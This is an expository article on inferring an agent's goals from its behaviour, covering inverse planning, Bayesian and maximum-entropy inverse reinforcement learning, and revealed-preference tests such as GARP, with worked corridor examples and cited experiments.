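# Inferring goals from behaviour: searching for models that make actions rational, and inverse planning

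## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The observer sees its actions, and usually its surroundings, but never its wants or beliefs. Psychologists study the problem because people solve it constantly, mostly without noticing. Computer scientists study it for more practical reasons, such as building robots that can infer the purpose of a demonstration and pursue it in a new building, where copying the movements would fail. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the more ambitious hope that machines could learn what people value by watching them, so that nobody has to write those values down by hand.

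Inferring a goal is hard even in simple cases, because different pairs of beliefs and desires can explain the same action. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* opens with a woman who is walking down a street, then suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may have noticed that she was going the wrong way, left something behind, or seen someone she wanted to avoid. Each explanation pairs a desire with a belief, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. For example, a man who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sunshine and want to return the umbrella to its owner.

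### The principle of rationality

Inferring a goal from behaviour requires an assumption about how desires and beliefs lead to action. The usual assumption is the principle of rationality, which *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) describes as the expectation that agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs about the world. Under this assumption, the route a person takes is evidence of what they want and believe. Someone who walks straight past a bakery probably either does not want bread or thinks the bakery is shut.

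Baker and colleagues take the principle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who made it part of what he called the intentional stance. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the physics and assumes the thing will behave as designed. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it has springs or chips inside. When even the design is inaccessible, one can take the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will further its goals in the light of those beliefs.

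Dennett's rule for the beliefs an agent ought to have is to credit it with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has put within reach. For desires, the interpreter starts with basics such as survival, food and comfort. False beliefs and self-destructive desires are possible, but each needs a special explanation of how the agent acquired it. The interpreter also assumes perfect rationality at first and revises downward when circumstances require it. Dennett mostly sets aside the question of how far to revise, and critics have pressed him on it. Datteri (2026) reports the complaint that the assumption of perfect rationality is too strong, since people, who surely have minds, often fail to make the most rational choice in laboratory reasoning tasks.

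Dennett's method works out an agent's beliefs and desires from its situation, then uses them to predict its behaviour. Goal inference works in reverse, starting from the behaviour. A prediction can turn out to be wrong, but someone who already knows the behaviour can adjust the beliefs and desires until they fit. Dennett's own example is the lectern in a lecture room, which does exactly what it would do if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. This attribution fits perfectly but predicts nothing the audience didn't already know. Any method that infers goals from behaviour needs a way to handle attributions like this.

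### States, rewards and policies

To make the principle into something one can compute, researchers use a standard model of decision making, the Markov decision process (MDP). In the definition that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give, an MDP consists of

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
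- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate reward that the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.

The next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent may be unsure what its action will do, but it always knows which state it is in.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It covers states the agent may never reach, so it contains much more than a record of what the agent did. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, often with later rewards counting for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An optimal agent always picks an action with the highest Q.

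Real agents do not always manage this, so the theory also has to describe how an agent gets from what it wants to what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner captures all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. If the agent has uncertain beliefs, the planner takes those in too. A perfect planner returns an optimal policy. A Boltzmann-rational planner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where β sets how reliably it chooses good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the planner approaches perfection. In between, it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The definition also allows stranger planners, such as one that always takes the worst available action.

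An agent's behaviour depends on its reward function, its beliefs and its planner, but an observer sees only the behaviour. If all three are unknown, the behaviour can't determine the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward. Every workable method therefore has to assume something about the planner.

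### A walk along a corridor

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right, with shop A in cell 0 and shop B in cell 4. An agent starts in cell 2 and can step left or right. Each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the shop it wants. An observer who knows the layout sees the agent step right to cell 3, then left, back to cell 2.

Neither goal makes the agent's behaviour optimal. If it wants A, it should have gone left at once. If it wants B, it should not have turned round one step from the door. Either way, a trip of two steps will now take at least four.

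Suppose instead that the agent prefers B but would settle for A, and that it can see whether B's door is open from cell 3 but not from cell 2. Stepping right is then sensible if the agent prefers B strongly enough and B is likely enough to be open. If the agent finds the door shut, turning left is sensible too. A perfectly rational agent might therefore make the same moves as before.

An MDP in which the state includes whether B is open has no room for this story, because the agent would know about the door from the start and would have nothing to find out. The story needs a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent does not see the state. It receives an observation, whose probability depends on its last action and on the state which that action led to, and it keeps a belief: a probability for every state the world might be in. After action a and observation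 o, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule,

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s, and O is the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. Even seeing nothing can be informative. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four cells, the third of which is its goal. At first it thinks itself equally likely to be in any of the other three. Its moves succeed nine times in ten and otherwise go the wrong way. If it steps east and does not see the goal, its belief that it is in the first cell falls from a third to 0.10, and its belief in the second and in the fourth rises to 0.45 each.

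A policy in a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, without separating acting from looking. The step to cell 3 brings the agent nearer to B and also lets it see the door. An optimal agent accounts for both effects in a single expected reward.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment very like the corridor. A hungry student leaves an office from which he can see a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck in the far parking spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, which was not on campus that day. So people readily infer a goal that is absent from the scene, as long as the agent could have believed it was there.

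### Two ways of working backward

A *rationalising search* takes a class of candidate models. Each model specifies what the agent wants, what it believes and, where that is in question, what environment it takes itself to be in. The search returns every model in the class under which the observed behaviour is optimal:

{ m in the class : the observed behaviour is optimal under m }.

Inferring a goal from behaviour means searching for models that would make the actions rational. The set of such models may be empty or enormous. When the models differ only in their reward functions, researchers call this set the feasible reward set.

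*Inverse planning* takes a list of candidate models, a prior probability for each, and an assumed planner, normally a noisy one such as the Boltzmann planner. It returns a probability for each model on the list, by Bayes' rule:

P(m | actions) ∝ P(actions | m) × P(m).

The term P(actions | m) is the likelihood, the probability that the assumed planner would produce these actions if m were true.

The two methods can give different results in the corridor example. If the only candidate models are "wants A" and "wants B", the search finds no model that makes the detour rational, which is a sign that the right model is missing. Inverse planning must still divide a total probability of 1 between the same two candidates, however badly both fit. If we add an agent that prefers B and checks the door, the search returns every version of that agent for which the detour is rational, without ranking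 them. Inverse planning ranks the versions, partly according to the observer's priors.

The approaches also tend to differ in what they hold fixed. A rationalising search fixes the standard of optimality and can leave almost everything else open. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) goes furthest, seeking every combination of goal and environment for which a system's policy is optimal. The environment here is the world the system acts as if it were in, which need not be the real one. The paper can seek all these combinations because it assumes the observer knows what the system would do after any sequence of inputs, whereas the observer of the corridor has seen only two steps. Inverse planning fixes the planner and the list of candidates. In the 2009 maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, the list held only goals, and the model agent's beliefs always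 matched the maze. The food-truck model lets beliefs vary too, but only over a predefined grid of possibilities.

An exact search rejects a candidate over a single wasted step, but looser versions tolerate some error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator an allowance ε and keeps every reward function under which that demonstrator falls short of the best achievable total by at most ε. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines a similar set for an expert whose shortfall lies in a known range. Both still either keep a candidate or reject it. Under a Boltzmann planner, a mistake only lowers a candidate's probability, never quite to zero, and larger mistakes lower it more. With β = 1, for example, a move that wastes two steps is about seven times less likely than the best move.

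Which treatment is better depends on what the observer knows. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe argued in their early paper that goal inference has too many sources of uncertainty, and too few constraints, for pure deduction to succeed. The feasible set partly supports this, since it always contains useless members, such as the reward function that assigns the same reward to everything and so makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, argue that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood tends to favour whatever the demonstrators do often, whether or not it serves their goal. They construct sets of demonstrations that come arbitrarily close to identifying the right rewards, but on which a standard likelihood method still errs by a fixed amount. Their own guarantee requires someone to set the allowances in advance, and an allowance that is too small can exclude the true reward.

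Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means recovering a reward function from behaviour. The term covers methods of both kinds, which can make the literature confusing. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) began with a rationalising search. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then suggested heuristics for picking one under which the policy clearly outperforms the alternatives. Bayesian IRL is effectively inverse planning. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior over reward functions and update it with a likelihood built from the Q-values of the observed actions. Maximum-entropy IRL also uses a likelihood, but the version presented in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) chooses the reward weights that make the demonstrations most probable, so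 it returns one reward function and no probabilities for the others.

The answer can also be a set of reward functions when the planner is imperfect. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines this set for a Boltzmann planner, which is noisy, as all the reward functions that would lead it to exactly the observed action probabilities. Under each planner the paper considers, many reward functions fit the agent's policy even if the observer knows all of it, and they can recommend different behaviour in a new environment.

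## How does inverse planning assign probabilities to goals?

Inverse planning starts from a list of goals the agent might have. For each goal g on the list, the observer solves the planning problem that an agent with that goal would face. The solution is a value Q_g(s, a) for every action a in every state s. The Boltzmann-rational planner then turns these values into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)),

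where the sum runs over every action a′ that the agent could take in state s. To get the likelihood of a goal, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the actions the agent actually took:

P(actions | g) = P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g).

Bayes' rule then weights each likelihood by the goal's prior, and dividing by the total over all the goals gives the posterior probabilities.

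An observer can multiply the action probabilities because the planner chooses each action based only on the goal and the current state. If actions have random effects, the likelihood also contains the transition probabilities, but these are the same for every goal and cancel. An observer who sees where the agent goes, but not what it tried to do, has to add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have produced each move. Baker and colleagues did this in their early paper. They also computed Q slightly differently, as the value of an action for an agent that will keep making occasional mistakes rather than act optimally from then on.

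The planning step needs a model of the world as the agent sees it, including the cost of each action. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* that researchers often write this model by hand in advance.

### What β does

β controls how much the observer can learn from one action. At β = 0, where choices are random, every goal has the same likelihood, and the observer ends up with the prior, however long the agent goes on moving. As β grows, a single wasted step counts more and more heavily against a goal. In the limit, only goals that make every action optimal keep any probability, which is the answer an exact rationalising search would give, weighted by the prior. If the list contains no such goal, the probability goes to whichever goal makes the agent's mistakes cheapest in total.

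Between these extremes, Baker and colleagues note a trade-off: a higher β fits shortest paths very well but erratic ones very badly, while a lower β fits most paths moderately well but none closely. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, since doubling every reward changes the probabilities exactly as doubling β does.

Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, derive the exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the observer knows only the average value of the actions that the agent chooses in some state. Many distributions over actions have that average, and the Boltzmann distribution is the most spread out of them, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. This justifies the distribution as an assumption for an observer who knows nothing else, but it doesn't show that real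 agents make mistakes in this pattern, and an agent with a systematic bias won't.

### Two steps in the corridor

The agent in the corridor starts in cell 2, between shop A in cell 0 and shop B in cell 4. It steps right, then left, and each step has a reward of −1. This example uses β = 1 and a list of only two goals, "wants A" and "wants B", each with prior probability 0.5.

From cell 2, an agent that wants B is two steps from its goal if it goes right, so Q = −2. If it goes left it will need four steps in all, so Q = −4. The probability that it steps right is therefore

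e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.88.

For an agent that wants A, the figures are reversed, so it steps right with probability 0.12. With equal priors, observing the step right raises the probability that the agent wants B to 0.88.

Then the agent turns left in cell 3. An agent that wants A needs three steps from there if it turns left and five if it first continues to cell 4, so it turns left with probability 0.88. An agent that wants B needs one step if it continues and three if it turns left, so it turns left with probability 0.12. The likelihood of both steps together is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.105 under either goal, so A and B are equally probable again, at 0.5 each.

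No value of β breaks this tie, because each goal makes one of the two steps correct and the other a mistake of the same size. The likelihoods do suggest that neither goal explains the moves well, since an agent that tossed a coin at every step would produce them with probability 0.25, more than twice their probability under either goal. The posterior probabilities don't show this, because Bayes' rule keeps only the ratio between the likelihoods.

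We now add the agent that checks the door from cell 3. To this agent, reaching B is worth 10 if B is open and 0 if B is shut, and reaching A is worth 5. It thinks B has a 0.5 chance of being open, but B turns out to be shut.

- If the agent steps right, it pays 1 and sees the door. If B is open, it goes on and gets 10 − 1 = 9. If B is shut, it walks back to A and gets 5 − 3 = 2. So Q = −1 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5.
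- If it steps left, its best plan is to carry on to A, so Q = 5 − 2 = 3.
- The gap is 1.5, and it steps right with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·⁵) = 0.82.
- In cell 3, with B shut, turning left is worth 2. Going on to cell 4 and then back is worth 5 − 5 = 0. It turns left with probability 0.88.

The likelihood of the agent that checks is 0.82 × 0.88 = 0.72. If all three hypotheses have the same prior, its posterior probability is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.105 + 0.105) = 0.77.

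| Hypothesis | Right from cell 2 | Left from cell 3 | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| Wants B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| Prefers B, checks the door | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

"Wants A" fell from 0.5 to 0.11 because the observer thought of another explanation, although the agent did nothing new between the two calculations. The observer could add more goals. For example, an agent that wants to touch cell 3 and then go to A has a likelihood of 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78, slightly higher than that of the agent that checks. With equal priors on all four goals, this odd goal gets a posterior probability of 0.45, while the more sensible goal of checking gets 0.42. A posterior probability from inverse planning always depends on the list of goals and the prior, which someone has to choose.

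### Fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals

Much of the work of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum is about which candidate goals to consider. In their early paper, they allowed an agent in a small grid world to have either the goal of reaching a place or the goal of reaching it by way of another point. Almost any path is efficient for some choice of intermediate point, so they set the prior to favour the simple goals, which have no such point, by a constant factor.

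Repeated evidence can outweigh this prior. The observer applies the penalty for a complicated goal only once, but multiplies in a new likelihood for each path. In the corridor, the goal "touch cell 3, then go to A" makes the detour about 7.4 times more likely than "wants A" does. If the observer initially considers the complicated goal 50 times less probable, one detour leaves it at odds of about 1 to 7. After a second detour of the same kind the odds are about even, and after a third they are 8 to 1 in its favour.

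The 2009 paper by Baker and colleagues compares three families of goals, all with the same noisy planner.

In the simplest model, M1, the agent pursues a single goal until it reaches it. Under M1, a detour can only be noise, so an erratic path requires a lower β.

In M2, the goal can change after each action with probability γ. If the agent in the corridor redraws its goal at random with probability 0.25 after each step, and always plans as if its current goal were permanent, the probability that it now wants A after the two steps is 0.67. With γ = 0 it would be 0.5, as before. With γ = 1 it would be 0.88, because only the last step would count. Baker and colleagues use this extreme case to represent a simple rule of thumb, that an agent wants whatever it last moved towards.

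In M3 the agent may have a subgoal, with prior probability κ. In the mazes, the model allows at most one subgoal, which can be anywhere on the grid. The further a path strays from the shortest route to the goal, the more steps must be attributed to chance if there is no subgoal, and the stronger the evidence for one. The evidence is stronger still when several paths from different starting points pass through the same spot.

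Baker and colleagues suggest choosing between families by how probable each makes all the observed paths, averaged over the goals it contains. In the corridor, fixed goals give the two steps a probability of 0.105, and goals that change at the rate above give them 0.14. For the animations in their first experiment, the log-probabilities were −641.9 with changing goals, −651.6 with subgoals and −773.6 with fixed goals, where higher is better. In the third experiment, where some agents kept passing through the same midpoint, subgoals scored highest with −236.5, against −294.3 and −457.2 for the other two. In both experiments, the highest-scoring family also best matched what participants said. This method can only compare families that someone has already written down.

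### When the agent's beliefs are unknown too

The calculation above stipulated the belief and desires of the agent that checks the door. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) infers both. It models the hungry student among the food trucks as a POMDP. The hypotheses about his desires form a grid in which each of the three trucks can be worth −20, 0, 20 and so on up to 100 to him, which makes 343 possible sets of desires. A similar grid covers what he might believe at the start about the parking spot he can't see.

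For each set of desires, the program finds an approximately optimal plan. For each starting belief, it uses the student's line of sight at every step to work out what he would see and how his belief would change. It then applies the same exponential formula as before, but the value of an action now depends on the student's beliefs as well as his location. This gives a probability for every combination of belief and desire.

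In the corridor, the trade-off between belief and desire can be exact. Suppose B is worth 8 to the agent instead of 10, but it thinks B has a 0.7 chance of being open instead of 0.5. Stepping right is again worth 4.5, and the likelihood of the two steps is again 0.72. The same holds whenever

(chance that B is open) × (worth of B − 3) = 3.5.

The 3 appears because an agent that goes on to an open B gains B's worth minus 3, compared with turning back to A. These two steps give no evidence about where the agent lies on this curve, so its inferred position depends entirely on the prior.

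Even a large grid leaves some behaviour unexplained. In five of the 78 scenarios that Baker and colleagues built, a student took the long way round the building, which no belief or desire on the grid could justify. Inverse planning still returns probabilities for such a path, but has to treat part of it as a mistake.

The 2011 model assumes the observer can see the whole scene, as the corridor calculation does when it takes B to be shut. The later food-truck model of Baker and colleagues drops this assumption. It assigns a probability to each combination of how the world is, what the agent sees of it, how the agent's belief changes as a result, and what the agent then does. The observer can sum over any of these that aren't of interest, and can learn about the world from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the observer in the corridor can't see the door either, and also gives it a 0.5 chance of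 being open. The likelihood of the agent that checks falls to 0.41 and its posterior probability to 0.66. The probability that B is shut rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because an agent that had just found the door shut would probably turn back.

These inferences depend on the model's assumption that each step carries a small constant penalty. Without it, a detour would be no worse than the direct route, and the agent's choice between them would reveal much less. Baker and colleagues chose the value of β that brought the model closest to their participants' judgements, rather than measuring it independently, so β partly describes how rational people expect others to be.

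### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A goal such as "reach shop B" is a very restricted reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir let the reward in each state be any number within bounds. Their likelihood is the one above, with the optimal Q-values and with a parameter α in place of β. They assume that the agent has a fixed policy and is no longer exploring, so the probabilities of its actions multiply as before.

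When rewards can vary this freely, the inference depends more on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, a prior that favours rewards near zero if most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the range if the agent is likely to have a few definite goals. In simulated dungeon games they tried a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, on the grounds that whether a door is locked makes no difference once the agent has the treasure. The rewards inferred with this prior were closer to the true ones than those inferred with a uniform or Gaussian prior.

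There are far too many reward functions to list, so the method samples them. An algorithm called PolicyWalk starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change to it. It accepts the change with a probability that depends on how the posterior probability of the new reward function compares with that of the old one. Solving the planning problem from scratch each time would be slow, so the algorithm keeps the current optimal policy and updates it only when the new rewards make some other action better. In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability.

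The usual summary of the samples is their average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the task is to act on the agent's behalf, the optimal policy for the average reward function has the lowest expected loss. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the policy that is best for the average reward also has the highest average value. The average is a less trustworthy account of what the agent wants, because the posterior often has several peaks and the average can fall between them, on a reward function that explains the behaviour badly.

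Ramachandran and Amir also show a link to the rationalising search. If the observer knows the agent's whole policy and the policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one of these priors, the Laplace prior, which favours rewards close to zero.

In their derivation, they write the posterior as the prior times exp(α × the sum of the Q-values of the observed actions), divided by a single constant. But the sum that makes the action probabilities add up to 1 in each state differs between reward functions, so it should stay in the formula. In the corridor, the two observed actions have Q-values of −2 and −3 if the agent wants B, and −4 and −3 if it wants A. Comparing only the totals, −5 and −7, would give B a probability of 0.88, but the full calculation gives a tie. The shortcut favours B only because the agent happened to be close to it.

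### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. They describe each path by counts of its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take its reward to be a weighted sum of these counts. In a world without randomness, the probability of a path is

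P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Σ exp(reward of each possible path).

The formula comes from requiring the model's average feature counts to match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions over paths meet this requirement, and the formula gives the most spread-out one. The method then finds the feature weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It raises the weight of any feature that appears more often in the demonstrations than in the model's predictions, lowers the weight of any that appears less often, and stops when the frequencies match. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

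Ziebart and colleagues give an example that shows how scoring actions differs from scoring paths. Three equally good routes lead from one place to another. One has its own road from the start, while the other two share their first road and then split. If the agent chooses action by action, it takes each first road half the time because both are equally good, so the separate route gets a probability of 0.5 and the other two get 0.25 each. If the exponential applies to whole paths, each route gets a third. More generally, a planner that chooses action by action gives less probability to routes through places with many branches, and the best route may not be the most likely one.

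The two models are closer than this makes them look. One can get the path probabilities from a planner that chooses action by action, if the value of a state is not the value of its best action but a "soft" value, which Ruiz-Serra and Harré define as

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

A junction with two equally good exits then has a value log 2 higher than a junction with one such exit. In the example, the shared road becomes twice as likely as the separate one, so each route has a probability of one third. The change makes little difference in the corridor. If we count paths of every length, the probability of B after the step right is 0.84 instead of 0.88, and after the turn left A and B are equally likely again.

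Which model fits better depends on how a person chooses a route. The path model better describes someone who compares complete routes on a map before leaving, and the action model better describes someone who decides at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the rest from their starts and destinations. The path model's best guess was slightly better, sharing 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real route, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action model. Its advantage was clearer in the probabilities, with an average log-probability for the real routes of −6.85, compared with −7.91 under the action model.

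Once they had the weights, Ziebart and colleagues could also use the first part of a taxi's trip to infer where it was going, by applying Bayes' rule to a list of five destinations. A destination is likely if the route so far, plus a reasonable route for the rest of the trip, compares well with other routes from the start to that destination. In one example, a taxi heads west. This would be a very inefficient way to start a trip to any of the three eastern destinations, so they get little probability. The route fits both remaining destinations, so their relative probabilities depend mainly on the prior, which reflects how often taxis went to each.

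## How can one find the goals for which behaviour is optimal?

Finding the goals for which behaviour is optimal requires a way to test whether the agent could have done better under a given goal, and a way to find all the goals under which it could not. Neither requires a probability for every action. Economists had such a test for shopping decades before computer scientists sought one for sequences of actions, and shopping is the easier case to start with.

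### Purchases and prices

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study preferences through purchases, without measuring utility. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could afford another, the purchase reveals that they like the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, they must like the first more, because they could have bought the second and spent the change on something else.

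If one purchase reveals a preference for x over y and another a preference for y over z, the shopper should also like x at least as much as z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions along such chains. If the purchases reveal, directly or through a chain, that x is at least as good as y, then x must cost at least as much as y at the prices at which the shopper bought y. Otherwise the shopper passed over a cheaper option that was at least as good.

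Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better will satisfy GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse: if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase on the list optimal. So a finite list of purchases can't rule out a utility function with these properties unless it rules out every utility function in which more is better.

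Afriat's theorem also shows how to build the function. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention*, present it in a general form that covers budgets of almost any shape. For ordinary prices, write p_t·x for the cost of bundle x at the prices of purchase t. The observer looks for a utility u_t for each purchase and a positive number λ_t, roughly the value of an extra unit of money at the time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

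u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

GARP holds exactly when such numbers exist. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can solve them quickly. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest of the values u_t + λ_t (p_t·x − p_t·x_t).

As an example of failure, suppose there are two goods. At prices (1, 2), a buyer takes the bundle (1, 2) for 5, although (2, 1) would have cost only 4. Later, at prices (2, 1), the same buyer takes (2, 1) for 5, although (1, 2) would have cost only 4. Each purchase reveals a strict preference, and the two preferences contradict each other. Afriat's inequalities become u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers must be positive. The contradiction can be avoided only by dropping the assumption that more is better, but then a function that gives every bundle the same utility would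 explain any purchases.

If the buyer had made the two purchases the other way round, each chosen bundle would have cost 4 and the other 5, more than the buyer could afford. The inequalities then have many solutions. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the two bundles can have equal utility, or either can have up to 1 more than the other. So purchases that pass the test may not show which of two bundles the buyer prefers.

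### Near misses and easy tests

GARP either holds or fails, and a single mistake by the shopper can make it fail. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how badly the choices violate it. For a given number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example that fails GARP, the shopper spent 5 each time and the rejected bundle cost 4, so the index is 0.8.

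Economists often read this as a waste of 20 per cent of income. The example allows that reading if the utility of x units of the first good and y of the second is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. Both bundles then have a utility of 4, and the buyer twice paid 5 for something available for 4. Under some other utility functions, the waste would be larger. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, calls the reading questionable and shows that an agent with less stable preferences than another can get the better score. It seems safer to treat the index as a measure of how far one must relax the test before some utility function fits.

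Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave the test to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, with a different exchange rate each time. They were paid 25 cents for each point in one randomly chosen account from one randomly chosen round. The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average before a person's contradictions disappeared. Only 269 people, or 22.8 per cent, had no violations, even though the analysis treated divisions within one point of each other as the same. An exact search would therefore have found no utility function for more than three quarters of the participants.

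Among 517 households, those in which the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher on the index had about 18 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that the index measures more than skill at laboratory games, though the estimate is imprecise.

Passing the test means little if random choices would pass too. Suppose someone picks a random point on each of the two budget lines in the failed example. The choices contradict each other only if each falls in the third of its line that was also affordable at the other prices. This happens one time in nine, so random choices pass eight times in nine. If the shopper gets richer while prices stay the same, the budget lines never cross and every pair of choices passes. Market data often come close to this.

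The Dutch experiment avoided the problem by using 25 random budget lines that crossed often. For comparison, the researchers simulated 25,000 people who chose at random. The simulated people had an average index of 0.659, and about 5 per cent of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. The participants were therefore much more consistent than random choosers, though most were not perfectly consistent.

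But consistency doesn't make a goal sensible. Someone who puts every point into the first account, however poor the exchange rate, scores a perfect 1. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of every choice to each person's data, with the two accounts swapped. The accounts were equally likely to pay, so a person who cared only about money should have passed this test too. The average score fell to 0.733.

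### From purchases to policies

When an agent moves through a world, each action affects its later choices. A step away from a shop, for example, may be a mistake or the start of a better route. A test of optimality therefore has to compare whole plans, and there can be enormously many of them.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell give a short test of whether a reward function makes a policy optimal, for an observer who knows the entire policy and how the world works. It relies on the standard fact that if no single deviation from a policy in an MDP increases expected reward from any state, no combination of deviations does either. The observer therefore only has to check that, in every state, the policy's own action is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then following the policy.

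Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and collect them in a list R. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, P_a the table when it takes action a everywhere, and γ the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The values of the states under the policy satisfy V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

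(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. In words, following the policy leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as the one that a would lead to. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, prove a version for rewards that depend on the action too. Both conditions are linear in the rewards, like Afriat's inequalities, so finding a reward function is again a linear programming problem.

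If R is zero or any other constant, the left side is zero, so the condition holds for any policy. In the shopping test, the assumption that more is better ruled out constant functions, but no similar assumption is obvious for the cells of a corridor.

A row of three cells shows how much else is left. The agent always steps right, and stays put when it reaches the end. If the rewards for each step spent in the cells are r₀, r₁ and r₂, from left to right, Ng and Russell's condition reduces to

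r₂ ≥ r₁ and r₀ ≤ r₁ + γ(r₂ − r₁).

With γ = 0.9, the rewards (0, 0, 1) pass, and they are the obvious explanation for an agent that heads right. But (0.9, 0, 1) also passes. Here the left cell's reward is nearly as high as the right cell's, and the agent crosses a cell with no reward to reach the slightly higher one.

Ng and Russell suggested using margin to choose among the remaining reward functions. The margin in a state is the gap between the value of the policy's action and that of the next best action. Their method selects the reward function that maximises the total margin minus a penalty for the total size of the rewards, with every reward kept within fixed bounds. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the margin favours rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from the alternatives, and the penalty favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

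With γ = 0.9, the total margin for the three cells is 3.42r₂ − 1.62r₁ − 1.8r₀. Let the rewards range from −1 to 1, and let c be the weight of the penalty.

- If c = 1, the method returns (−1, −1, 1): the agent dislikes the first two cells and likes the third.
- If c = 2, it returns (0, 0, 1), the obvious goal.
- If c = 4, the penalty outweighs every margin and the method returns (0, 0, 0).

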